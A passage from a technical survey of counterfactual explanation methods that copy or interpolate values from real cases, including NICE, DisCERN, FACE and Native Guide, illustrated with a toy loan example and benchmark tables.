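| 2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | already copied | keep the income; approved |

The applicant learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £40,000 and four years in her job. This counterfactual changes two of her feature values and lies at a distance of 0.4 from her original application, compared with three changes and a distance of 0.6 for case A itself.

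The search always succeeds because each round takes one feature off the list, so after at most m rounds the current instance is identical to the neighbour, which the model puts in the other class. The reward affects only the order of copying, so a bad reward can't make the search fail. The guarantee does require at least one correctly classified case with the wanted outcome, as Dandl and colleagues point out. A program that runs out of time can stop early and return the neighbour.

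If d features differ, the program makes at most d + (d − 1) + … + 1 = d(d + 1)/2 candidates. For k stored cases, the worst-case running time is

O(k·m + m²·F)

where F is the cost of running the model once. The first term is the search for the neighbour and the second is the copying. On census data with 39,073 training cases and 14 features, the whole process took 29 milliseconds for a neural network and 1.1 seconds for a random forest, which is slower to run.

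### Three rewards

Brughmans and colleagues offer a choice of three rewards. Here, ŷ is the query's predicted class (−1 or 1), f is the model's score, p is the instance kept in the previous round, c is a candidate, and AE is an autoencoder's error in rebuilding an instance.

- Sparsity: ŷ · (f(p) − f(c))
- Proximity: ŷ · (f(p) − f(c)) / (d(x, c) − d(x, p))
- Plausibility: ŷ · (f(p) − f(c)) · (AE(p) − AE(c))

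The sparsity reward is the progress towards the other class. Every candidate adds one change, so this is also the progress per change. The proximity reward is the progress per unit of distance. In round one of the toy example, the proximity rewards are 10 for years, 5 for income and 4 for debt. Each copied value adds the same distance, 0.2, so the order is the same as for sparsity. Brughmans and colleagues found that the two versions often return the same counterfactual.

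The plausibility reward is meant to favour changes that make progress and reduce the autoencoder's error. However, mixing two real cases usually raises the error. The last factor is then negative, so the more progress a change makes, the lower its reward. Suppose that in the toy example each of the first two copied values raises the error by 0.1. The rewards in round one are −0.2 for years, −0.1 for income and −0.08 for debt, so the program copies the debt first, then the income, and finally the years, and returns case A. This answer is plausible, but only because the program chose so badly that it had to copy every value. This may partly explain why the plausibility version does fairly well on plausibility in tests.

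Brughmans and colleagues give the example of a 52-year-old saleswoman who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year. The sparsity and proximity versions change only her capital gains, to $5,178. The plausibility version also changes her age to 54, the same as the neighbour's. None of the three versions copies the neighbour's 50-hour working week.

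### What a greedy search misses

NICE never undoes a copied value, so it can return more changes than necessary. Suppose the toy applicant's neighbour has an income of 55, a debt of 10 and 3 years employed. Copying the income alone would be enough, at a distance of 0.5. The proximity version, which is designed to keep the distance short, copies the extra year first because it adds 10 points per unit of distance, against 5 for income. The lender still refuses, so the program copies the income as well and returns the whole neighbour, at a distance of 0.6. The sparsity version copies the income first and stops there, at the shorter distance of 0.5.

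The sparsity version can't make this mistake with the toy lender, whose score is a plain sum, because taking the largest gains first always gives the fewest changes. It can go wrong when features interact. Suppose the lender also adds 3 points for applicants who have both a guarantor and a savings account. The query has neither, while the neighbour has both, plus one more year in the job. In the first round, copying either the guarantor or the savings account alone adds nothing, so the program copies the year. It then has to copy the other two as well, although those two alone would have been enough.

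Searching all combinations of one neighbour's values would fix both problems, but it could still miss a shorter explanation that uses another stored case, such as the single change to income that Keane and Smyth's method takes from case C.

SEDC replaces the query's values with means or most common values. Its general form, which Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han describe in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), searches more carefully. It keeps a list of the combinations it has tried and always extends the most promising one, so it can go back to an earlier choice. When a combination changes the decision, SEDC tests every smaller subset of it, which would expose the unnecessary year in the guarantor example. The number of subsets doubles with each additional change. NICE could use a quicker check, restoring the original values one at a time and keeping each one that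 leaves the decision changed.

### The benchmark

Brughmans and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 40 two-class datasets. They trained a neural network and a random forest on every dataset and explained 200 test cases per model, which makes 160,000 attempts. For each case they ranked the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10. The table gives the average ranks for the neural networks. DiCE is Mothilal and colleagues' optimiser, and GeCo is a genetic algorithm. The last column gives the share of counterfactuals that the random forest also puts in the other class.

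| Algorithm | Coverage | Time per query | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank | Valid for second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, neighbour unchanged | 100% | 4 ms | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 94.3% |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 15 ms | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 68.3% |
| NICE, proximity | 100% | 20 ms | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 68.7% |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 81 ms | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 81.3% |
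| What-If Tool | 100% | 6 ms | 5.33 | 5.34 | 3.11 | 85.6% |
| Keane and Smyth | 62.7% | 26 ms | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 | 43.4% |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 46 ms | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 | 45.6% |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 131 s | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 | 54.9% |
| Prototype-guided optimisation | 76.7% | 19 s | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 | 43.5% |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 1.6 s | 7.43 | 7.95 | 6.09 | 47.6% |

The sparsity and proximity versions of NICE clearly did best on the two properties they target. The results for random forests were similar, though every algorithm took longer. DiCE needed 34 minutes per query on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for the sparsity version of NICE. Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE and the prototype method without access to the models' gradients, to compare all the algorithms under the same conditions. Both methods would be faster with gradients.

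The ranks also exaggerate NICE's lead in quality. An algorithm that found no counterfactual for a query got the worst rank for that query, so low coverage worsens its average rank in every column. If missing answers had an average rank of 8, for example, SEDC's sparsity rank for the queries it answered would be about 1.8 instead of 3.16.

SEDC's failures to find an explanation are at least predictable. Replacing every value always produces the same average instance, so SEDC can explain any query from the opposite class if the search runs long enough. The toy lender would refuse the average applicant, who scores 4.8, so SEDC can explain every approval but not every refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that replacing values with means may suit a manager who wants to understand a refusal, while values that match similar approved applicants might be more useful to an applicant who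 wants advice. With such values, SEDC would closely resemble NICE.

### Real values in combinations that nobody had

A NICE counterfactual is usually less plausible than the unchanged neighbour, even though every value in it comes from the query or a real case. The unchanged neighbour ranked better than the sparsity and proximity versions on all four plausibility measures that used ranks, for both models. For example, it had a rank of 1.92 for average distance to the five nearest training cases, compared with 3.86 for the sparsity version. This is evidence against Guidotti's view that endogenous methods guarantee plausibility.

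Copying can go wrong with the census data, which record education twice, once as a qualification and once as a number. If the program copies only one of these, it creates a person with two different levels of education.

Unchanged neighbours also remained valid more often than the sparsity version's counterfactuals when tested on a different model. For counterfactuals generated for the neural network and tested on the random forest, the rates were 94.3% and 68.3%. With the models' roles reversed, they were 80.9% and 64.4%. The What-If Tool's neighbours, which need not be correctly classified, remained valid less often than NICE's (85.6% and 78.7%). This supports requiring correct classification, although the two methods also scale distances differently.

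But these tests favour real cases for reasons other than plausibility. The second model and the autoencoder learned from the same cases that the unchanged version returns, and a random forest can nearly memorise its training data. Copying also stops soon after the hybrid crosses the boundary. In the toy loan, a second lender with a threshold of 6.5 would approve case A, which has 6.8 points, and refuse the hybrid, which has 6.0, even if both were equally realistic. I think hybrids do lose plausibility, but how much is uncertain.

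### Deciding the order in advance

NICE chooses the next value to copy after each round, whereas DisCERN ranks the features beforehand by how much each contributes to a prediction. In *DisCERN*, Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues (2021) try measuring these contributions with LIME's local linear weights and with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The program finds the nearest unlike neighbour and copies its values in order of feature weight until the outcome changes. The copying takes at most one run of the model per feature, but computing the weights takes many more runs.

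The weights can describe the query's prediction or the neighbour's. SHAP compares an instance with a background set, and the three toy cases can serve as that set. The query's low income then contributes most to the refusal, followed by her years in the job. With these weights, DisCERN copies A's income and years and gets the same counterfactual as NICE. If the weights describe case A's prediction instead, the years contribute most to the approval, followed by the low debt. Copying those two values gives a different counterfactual, (30, 6, 4), also at a distance of 0.4.

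Before DisCERN, SHAP-C also used SHAP to order changes. Chou and colleagues describe it as ranking the features by SHAP value and then proceeding like SEDC. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) compares SEDC with SHAP-C and a LIME version, LIME-C. SEDC was clearly the fastest in the main results, but it was less dependable than LIME-C, and in a fair number of cases it reached its search limit before finding an explanation. Unlike these methods, DisCERN takes its values from a neighbour.

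Wiratunga and colleagues also tested a random order, a control that Keane and Smyth's experiment lacked. The table shows the average number of changed features for random forests on five datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Random order | Order by the neighbour's SHAP weights | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student activity | 95 | 21.6 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Loans | 77 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Income | 15 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
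| Credit cards | 15 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Blood alcohol | 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The order in which values are copied makes a large difference when there are many features and hardly any when there are few. On the loan data, DiCE changed fewer features than DisCERN, but it changed them by an average of 78% of their range, compared with 7% for DisCERN.

The student data recorded how often each of 74 students had opened each item of course material, and the model predicted whether they would get a high grade. In one explanation, the suggested changes were for a student to open the lecture notes one more time and a template for submitting coursework one fewer time. The second suggestion is absurd, and probably reflects a chance difference between two students that the program copied along with the useful differences.

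### Using the neighbour to compute the weights

LIME and SHAP ignore the neighbour whose values the program is about to copy. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2022), in *How close is too close?*, bring it in through integrated gradients, a technique for neural networks. The weight of feature k is

wₖ = (xₖ − nₖ) × (average slope of f in feature k on the straight line from n to x)

where n is the neighbour. The technique normally measures from a neutral baseline, such as an image of zeros. With the neighbour as the baseline, the weight estimates how much the score would change if the program copied that value. For the toy lender, whose slopes are constant, the estimate is exact: 2 points for years, 1 for income and 0.8 for debt. DisCERN then copies in the same order as the sparsity version of NICE. For a more complicated model, the orders can differ.

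On five datasets, integrated gradients led to fewer changed features than LIME or SHAP. Wijekoon and colleagues also compared DisCERN with NICE and DiCE on total change, the number of changed features times the average size of a change. DisCERN had the lowest total on four datasets. On the income data, for example, its total was 0.21, compared with 0.47 for NICE and 0.95 for DiCE. On the loan data, NICE had a lower total than DisCERN (0.46 compared with 0.60).

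The comparison has a serious problem, though. Wijekoon and colleagues report that NICE found valid counterfactuals for only 82% to 98% of queries, but the algorithm should always find one. They suggest that NICE may end in the wrong class when a dataset has more than two classes, but only one of their five datasets does. Their set-up must have differed somehow from the published algorithm, so the lead over NICE needs retesting.

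They also tried moving the neighbour closer to the query before copying its values. The first method searches again with the feature weights included in the distance, which returns another real case. The second steps from the neighbour towards the query and stops at the last point with the wanted outcome. Numerical features take their values from that point, while categorical features keep the neighbour's values. Both methods generally made the individual changes smaller but changed more features, although with LIME weights the first tended to make larger changes to fewer features.

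The toy example shows why. With steps of a tenth, the last approved point between A and the query is (37, 7.2, 3.4), where the earlier walk towards A stopped. It is barely past the threshold, so the program has to copy all three values. The average change falls from 0.2 to 0.14, but the total distance rises from 0.4 to 0.42.

PertCF, by Bayrak and Bach (2023), in *PertCF*, moves towards the neighbour instead of copying its numbers. It computes average SHAP values for each class and uses them both to find the neighbour and to set the size of each step:

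new value = old value + weight × (neighbour's value − old value)

For a categorical feature, the program takes the neighbour's value if it differs enough from the query's, according to a similarity table that an expert can supply. If the outcome hasn't changed, the program takes another step towards the neighbour, and if it has, the program steps back towards the query to find a closer counterfactual. With weights of one half, the toy query first becomes (35, 8, 3), which scores 4.9, and then (37.5, 7, 3.5), which scores 5.85 and gets the loan. Further steps narrow down where the boundary lies between these two points.

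Bayrak and Bach report that on two datasets PertCF produced closer and more stable counterfactuals than DiCE and CF-SHAP, another SHAP-based method, though DiCE changed fewer features. But they measured distance with PertCF's own similarity function, which gives PertCF an advantage.

### Several answers, numerical predictions and fixed features

The original NICE returns one counterfactual and works with two classes. For more classes, Brughmans and colleagues propose a reward based on the wanted class's probability minus that of the most probable other class. Dandl and colleagues extend NICE to numerical predictions by replacing the wanted class with a wanted range. The neighbour's prediction must lie in the range and be close to the neighbour's recorded outcome, and the reward measures how much closer a change brings the prediction to the range. In their example, a model predicts 343 nanograms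 of retinol per millilitre of a person's blood plasma, and raising the beta-carotene level alone is enough to reach the target of at least 500.

Their version can also keep copying values after the first success until it has rebuilt the neighbour, and return every candidate with the wanted outcome. In the toy loan this gives three counterfactuals: one with A's income and years, one with A's debt and years, and A itself. The later ones need more changes but may be more plausible.

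Neither version considers which features a person can change. For insurance premiums, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, choose the neighbour only from policyholders who match the query on the features that nobody can change. Copying then leaves those features unchanged and still succeeds for anyone who has a match. A simpler option would be to choose the neighbour as usual and not copy the fixed features. If the toy applicant can't change her income, no neighbour matches her, but copying only A's years and debt gets her approved. However, this option isn't guaranteed to succeed, because the program can run out of features to copy.

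Fernandes Machado and Huang also discard a recommendation unless the actual outcome is likely to meet the target. For one flood-insurance customer, moving belongings to the upper floors cut the predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. But the upper bound of the new prediction, at 80% confidence, was 0.56, so the actual ratio might not fall. The authors tested four techniques, including their version of NICE, on synthetic data about drivers, and between 0.2% and 3.8% of the recommendations passed this test at 80% confidence.

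## Choosing a case that can be reached through dense data

A recommendation can achieve the desired outcome and still be impossible to carry out. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender that tells low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary, which may be hard to do without first gaining skills. Using a stored case does not reduce this risk, because there may be no real people in the region between the query and the nearest approved applicant. The change is presumably possible if the records contain people at every stage between the two, but a gap may mean that something prevents the change.

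Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate this with four counterfactuals for one query. Two of them, including the closest, lie where there is hardly any data. The third is in a dense region, but a gap in the data separates it from the query. They would choose the fourth, which is further away than the third but connected to the query by an unbroken band of cases. They also point out that models tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, so a person who acts on a counterfactual from such a region may get the loan and then default.

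### How FACE works

1. Make every stored case a node in a graph, with the query as one of the nodes.
2. Join two nodes with an edge if the distance between them is at most ε.
3. Remove the edges that stand for forbidden moves, such as a change of sex or a fall in age.
4. Give each edge a weight that grows with its length and shrinks with the density of the data around it.
5. Mark a stored case as a target if the model gives it the wanted outcome with a confidence of at least t_p and the estimated density there is at least t_d.
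6. Find the cheapest path from the query to each target with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, and return the target whose path costs least.

An applicant can add her own restrictions. If she is unwilling to get divorced, the program removes the edges that involve a divorce. If she wants a change of job to count twice as much as a change of marital status, the program has to build a new graph.

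### The weights

Ideally, the cost of a path would be −log p added up along its whole length, where p is the density of the data. The program approximates this with one weight per edge, which it can compute in three ways:

- kernel density: wᵢⱼ = f(p̂((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2)) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖
- k-neighbour graph: wᵢⱼ = f(r / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, with r = k/(N·η_d)
- ε-graph: wᵢⱼ = f(ε^d / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

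In the experiments, f is −log. The length of the edge is ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, N is the number of cases, d is the number of features and η_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The kernel density estimate p̂ places a small bump over every stored case and adds the bumps up, and the first version evaluates it at the midpoint of the edge. The k-neighbour version joins each case to its k nearest neighbours and, like the ε-graph version, infers the density from the length of the edge. Both of these versions give one long step more weight than the total for several short steps over the same distance, and short steps are available only where data are dense.

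The k-neighbour formula comes from Alamgir and von Luxburg's *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012), which raises the distance inside f to the power d, the number of features, because the volume of a ball grows with the dth power of its radius. The FACE paper omits the power, so code that copies its formula gets the wrong density whenever there is more than one feature. Alamgir and von Luxburg's proof that their weights lead to the intended distances also assumes that f increases with density. The proof doesn't cover FACE, which needs f to decrease with density so that steps through dense data get low weights.

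A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, which makes its −log weight negative, but Dijkstra's algorithm requires non-negative weights. Poyiadzi and colleagues assume an estimator that stays between 0 and 1, so a program may have to rescale its densities before computing the weights.

Counting the steps would be worse than using any of these weights. Alamgir and von Luxburg show that the path with the fewest steps in a k-neighbour graph tends to run through sparse regions and even makes large detours around dense ones. Neighbours are further apart in sparse regions, so each step covers more distance.

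### A small graph

Suppose, for this section only, that the toy lender's files contain three more people.

| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case E | 40 | 10 | 2 | 4.0 | refused |
| Case F | 52 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | refused |
| Case G | 64 | 10 | 2 | 6.4 | approved |

Case A is still the nearest approved applicant, at a HEOM distance of 0.6 from the query, while G is 0.68 away. With a distance limit of 0.3, however, A has no edges, because its closest neighbour, E, is 0.4 away. The query connects to E, E to F and F to G, so the program returns G.

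A limit of 0.4 adds an edge between E and A. The table lists the resulting edge weights, calculated with made-up densities that are low around A.

| Edge | Length | Density at midpoint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to E | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| E to F | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| F to G | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| E to A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.20 |

The path to G has a total weight of 0.58 and the path to A has 1.34, so G remains the answer. If the program compared only path lengths, it would switch to A, because the path to A is 0.6 long and the path to G is 0.68.

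### The cost of the graph

A simple program builds the graph by comparing every pair of cases, about five billion pairs for 100,000 cases. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza estimate in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) that storing the full graph for that many cases takes close to 80 gigabytes. The program only has to build the graph once, as long as the weights stay the same.

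A single run of Dijkstra's algorithm from the query finds the shortest paths to all the targets, so the running times that two papers give for this search are too high. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the time for finding one path as O(|E| + |V| log |V|), for |E| edges and |V| nodes, and multiply it by the number of targets. Valero-Leal and colleagues also repeat the search for every target and arrive at N³ steps in the worst case.

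Memory is the more serious limit. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used the version of FACE in the CARLA software library, which stores a value for every pair of cases, and so had to work with a sample. Sampling thins out the data and can break a path that exists in the full records. Storing only each case's 50 nearest neighbours would keep all 100,000 cases with at most five million edges.

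### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) describe a different kind of gap in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. A flexible model can accidentally assign a small pocket of the input space to the wanted class, with no training cases in it. A counterfactual from such a pocket is valid, but it reflects a quirk of the model rather than the data.

They call a counterfactual e justified by a stored case a if the model classifies a correctly, gives e the same outcome, and a continuous path joins the two without crossing a decision boundary. Since a program can't check every point on a path, it looks for a chain

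e = e₀, e₁, …, e_N = a

in which each point is less than ε from the next and the model gives all of them the same outcome.

FACE's path runs from the query across the boundary through real cases, whereas Laugel and colleagues' chain starts at the counterfactual, stays on the same side of the boundary and needs only its last point to be a real case. A justified counterfactual can therefore lie in a region with no data. The toy lender approves a single connected region, so case A justifies every counterfactual for a refused applicant. An unchanged neighbour from NICE is always justified, because it is itself a correctly classified case.

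Laugel and colleagues measured how common unjustified counterfactuals are, meaning those that cannot be linked to a real case. They scattered points around each test instance, out to the nearest correctly classified case of another class. They then checked which of the points with that case's outcome could be linked to a real case, widening the search where necessary. Between 29% and 81% of the instances had unjustified counterfactuals nearby.

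They also tested three methods on the most exposed instances, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. HCLS is an optimiser that searches within a maximum distance for the highest probability of the wanted class. Growing Spheres is the random search described earlier. LORE normally produces rules, so they modified it to return counterfactuals.

| Dataset and model | Instances with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | HCLS failed | Growing Spheres failed | LORE failed |
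|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

The failure rates cover only the exposed instances, so the rates for all queries are probably lower. The iris figures rest on fewer than twenty flowers. On the housing and recidivism data, the methods failed at most 16% of the time, even though unjustified counterfactuals were often close by. The risk is real but much smaller than the 81% suggests. Laugel and colleagues conclude that using the training cases seems necessary for now, although the person explaining a model doesn't always have access to them.

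### Limits that decide the answer

In the toy graph, any distance limit below 0.24 leaves the applicant without an explanation. A limit of 0.3 does too if the lender requires a score of at least 6.5 for a confident approval, because only A scores that high.

Poyiadzi and colleagues show the same sensitivity on an artificial dataset with two features. In the k-neighbour version, two neighbours and a distance limit of 0.25 gave no counterfactual, four neighbours and a limit of 0.35 gave a good one, and ten neighbours and a limit of 0.80 gave a bad one. They suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears. They could see that the last counterfactual was bad by plotting the two features, but a lender whose data has 20 features could not check the result this way.

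A limit that works for one dataset is also a poor guide to the limit for another. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas et al., 2024), which extends FACE to explanations for groups, uses limits from 0.3 to 3.0 depending on the dataset.

Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) object in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* that a small limit excludes people in sparse regions, who often belong to under-represented groups, and splits the path into very many steps. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, likewise notes that data-driven recourse can only be as good as the dataset's density and diversity allow.

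Small and colleagues' own method, LocalFACE, doesn't build a graph of the whole dataset:

1. From the query, look at the nearest stored cases and move towards one that is close and has a high score from the model, partly keeping the direction of earlier steps. Repeat until the outcome changes.
2. Walk from the query to this end point again, collecting stored cases that lie in the right direction with dense data in between.
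3. Find the cheapest path through the cases collected.

The end point can be a generated instance near the stored cases. Two cases can be joined at any distance if the density between them stays above a threshold or, in a more lenient version, is above it on average. This allows longer steps, but density is also low around a person in a sparse region, so the new threshold could exclude her just as the old limit did. The lenient version also multiplies the length of a step by its average density, so of two permitted steps of equal length, the denser one counts as longer, which is the opposite of what FACE does.

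Small and colleagues tested LocalFACE on a model that predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care. LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 test patients, in under half a second on average. Each step needed access to only 0.28% of the training data.

### Density in many dimensions

Density is hard to estimate when there are many features, because the cases are spread thinly. In *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2024) tested how well graphs approximate density-weighted paths on distributions whose true paths they could compute. When they estimated density from the distances between neighbours, the graph's paths approached the true ones extremely slowly as the sample grew, even for a simple bell-shaped distribution in two dimensions. With many dimensions, the paths also became rough.

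Sorrenson and colleagues used a different function of density from FACE's, so their results don't carry over exactly, but still cast doubt on both versions of FACE that infer density from edge length. The team got much faster convergence by learning the density with a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into that of the data. They then smoothed the paths.

Valero-Leal and colleagues apply the same idea to counterfactuals. Their method, DAACE, learns the density and then uses a genetic algorithm to place the end point and up to three intermediate points anywhere in the input space. On 15 synthetic datasets with 4 to 54 features, it found better paths than FACE, even when FACE was given the true density. This is partly because FACE was limited to 1,000 sampled cases, while DAACE could use any point. A single intermediate point was usually enough.

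The ε-graph version of FACE did worse than nearly all the other methods, which suggests that a proper density estimate is worth the extra effort. The type of estimate also matters. A variant of DAACE with a Bayesian network, which is easier to inspect than a normalising flow, found better paths than FACE with a normalising flow when the penalty for sparse regions was low, but worse ones when it was high. Both DAACE variants give the person a generated end point instead of a stored case.

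### Paths that keep other options open

A plan that takes years may fail halfway, and the person then needs another one. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, therefore compare paths instead of looking only for the one that takes the least effort. They prefer paths that share their first steps with many alternatives. A full-time job and a university degree may both lead to a loan, for example, but starting one can rule out the other.

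One of their measures, opportunity potential, gives the share of the way to counterfactual a that also brings the person closer to counterfactual b. For straight paths it is

l = (z_a · z_b) / (z_a · z_a), cut off at 0 and 1

where z_a and z_b are the changes needed to reach a and b. In the toy loan, with each feature divided by its range, the whole way to A also brings the applicant closer to G, so l is 1. In the other direction it is only 0.29. A rise in income to £40,000 helps with both, but any further rise takes her away from A. An applicant who is unsure of her plans does better to start towards A, although FACE recommends G.

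Sokol and colleagues also extend the k-neighbour version of FACE with directed edges, so that a feature such as age can only increase. For changes that are possible but hard to reverse, they penalise the unwanted direction more heavily instead of forbidding it. On handwritten digits, they compare two paths from a 1 to a 9. The longer path scored slightly higher on ease of switching to other digits (0.41 against 0.38).

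### Other people's records are not a life history

The path to G passes through three people who earn £40,000, £52,000 and £64,000. The files don't show that any of them ever earned £30,000. They may have different professions, and the applicant may have no way of moving from one salary to the next. Following the path would in effect require her to more than double her income, which is the kind of advice FACE is meant to prevent. The optimiser's suggestion only requires her to stay in her job for another two and a half years. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to check whether their paths match the changes that people really make.

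The intensive-care study shows how a path through real patients' data can be unsuitable for a particular patient. The model judged a patient not ready for discharge, although a consultant had already discharged them successfully. On the path that LocalFACE proposed, the patient briefly went back on a ventilator and ended with a shorter stay in intensive care than they had already had. Small and colleagues concede that nobody can shorten a past stay, but think the comparison could prompt a doctor to reconsider the case. That is a reasonable use for an expert, though the path isn't a treatment plan.

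Forbidding such moves requires someone to list them. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, combine rules from experts with causal relations inferred from the dataset, and do without a path altogether. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, keep the idea of a path but learn it from records that follow the same people over time. They assume that a move is easy if people in the same position often make it:

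cost of moving from x to x′ ∝ −log p(x′ | x)

where p(x′ | x) is the probability that a person in state x is in state x′ at the next time step. FACE's density measures how common a state is, whereas this probability measures how common the move is. A generative model learns these probabilities and proposes likely next states that would get the wanted decision.

In one example, a lender refuses a 29-year-old female software developer with savings of 83,000. Madaan and Bedathur's method suggests one more year in the job and savings of 127,000. FACE returns a 42-year-old man of another race with 602,000. Madaan and Bedathur's cost function for this dataset counts the years of waiting and adds 100 for certain impossible changes, such as getting younger. FACE's answers score 107 on average, compared with 1.25 for their method.

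The comparison is unfair to FACE, which evidently ran without rules forbidding any moves, although Poyiadzi and colleagues call such rules essential. It still shows that a snapshot of the population contains little information about which features can change. But Madaan and Bedathur generated the histories in all three of their datasets from rules they wrote, so the experiments can't show whether real careers and bank accounts are regular enough to learn from.

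## Time series, images, text and graphs

Each of the three columns in the toy lender's table means something by itself. A recorded heartbeat can have 96 values, one for each moment, and no single value means much. Changing only one of them usually produces a spike that no real heartbeat would have. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) therefore drops the limit of two changed features and calls for a change to one continuous stretch of the series. The natural unit of change is a recognisable region in an image, a word or phrase in a sentence, and a link between two nodes in a graph.

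Distance needs a new meaning too. Euclidean distance compares two series moment by moment, so it reacts strongly to timing. The series (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5, 0) have the same peak one step apart. The Euclidean distance between them is 7.1, while the first is only 5 away from a flat line of zeros. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for such shifts:

DTW(X, Y) = min Σ (xᵢ − yⱼ)²

The minimum is taken over all ways of pairing the points of the two series that keep them in order and leave none out. For the two peaks it is 0. This tolerance of shifts in time isn't always desirable, since a classifier may rely on a peak being late. Neither distance shows how a change is spread over time. As *What-If Explanations Over Time* points out, shifting one segment can produce the same Euclidean distance as adding fine noise everywhere, though the shift is much easier to understand.

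### Native Guide

Delaney and colleagues' method, Native Guide, copies values from a neighbour, as NICE does in tables, but it copies them as a block:

1. Find the training series closest to the query among those of another class.
2. Compute how much each moment contributes to the classification.
3. Take the neighbour's most influential short stretch and copy it into the query at the same moments.
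4. Run the model. If the outcome is the same, lengthen the stretch and copy again.

At worst, the stretch grows to cover the whole series and the program returns the neighbour itself. The program can produce a second explanation by starting again from the next nearest neighbour.

The weights in step 2 come from a class activation map, which is available for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer has a number of filters, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs. The network averages each filter's response over time and multiplies the averages by a set of weights to score each class. The map applies the same weights before averaging:

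M(t) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(t)

where Aₖ(t) is the response of filter k at moment t and wₖ is its weight for the class. For other models, SHAP can supply the contributions.

Suppose a model reports a machine fault when the average of six vibration readings is at least 3.5. The query is (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and its nearest unlike neighbour is (3, 4, 7, 6, 4, 3). Copying the neighbour's 7 into the query raises the average to only about 2.8, but copying both the 7 and the 6 raises it to 3.5, so the counterfactual is (2, 2, 7, 6, 2, 2). The change is short and easy to describe, but it creates a jump of 5 at the start of the copied stretch and a drop of 4 at the end, while consecutive readings in the neighbour never differ by more than 3.

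A variant that needs no weights moves the whole neighbour towards the query by averaging the two series. In the example, an average of 60% neighbour and 40% query is (2.6, 3.2, 5, 4.4, 3.2, 2.6), which just reaches the threshold. It has no sudden jumps and is closer to the query in Euclidean distance (4.3 against 6.4), but all six readings differ from the query's and none is a recorded value.

Plain averaging flattens peaks that occur at different times, so the two peaks of height 5 above would become two readings of 2.5. Weighted dynamic barycentre averaging avoids this by pairing the points with DTW, then averaging each pair. *M-CELS* (2024) uses the version of Native Guide with this averaging as its baseline, so results for "Native Guide" in different papers can come from different algorithms.

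### How well it did

Delaney and colleagues tested the copying version on five datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. The datasets cover heartbeats, traffic in a city's Chinatown, coffee spectra, hand movements and simulated signals. Each training set has only 20 to 100 series. The model was a convolutional network, and the baselines were the unchanged neighbour and Wachter and colleagues' optimiser. Delaney and colleagues also tried DiCE, but it didn't produce diverse counterfactuals in a reasonable time.

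They measured proximity as the distance from query to counterfactual divided by the distance from query to neighbour. Native Guide and the optimiser both came significantly closer than the neighbour in Manhattan and Euclidean distance. Native Guide's ratio cannot exceed 1, because its counterfactual equals the neighbour inside the copied stretch and the query everywhere else. The result for the largest single difference is more informative, because there the optimiser's counterfactuals were consistently further away than the neighbours, owing to isolated spikes.

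To test plausibility, the team ran four outlier detectors on the counterfactuals. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that each detector flagged, with the optimiser's figure first and Native Guide's second. The matrix profile in the last column measures how closely each stretch of a series resembles its other stretches.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | One-class SVM | One-class SVM on matrix profile |
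|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated signals | 15% / 9% | 9% / 0% | 69% / 50% | 61% / 34% |
| Chinatown traffic | 48% / 37% | 11% / 0% | 44% / 7% | 87% / 22% |
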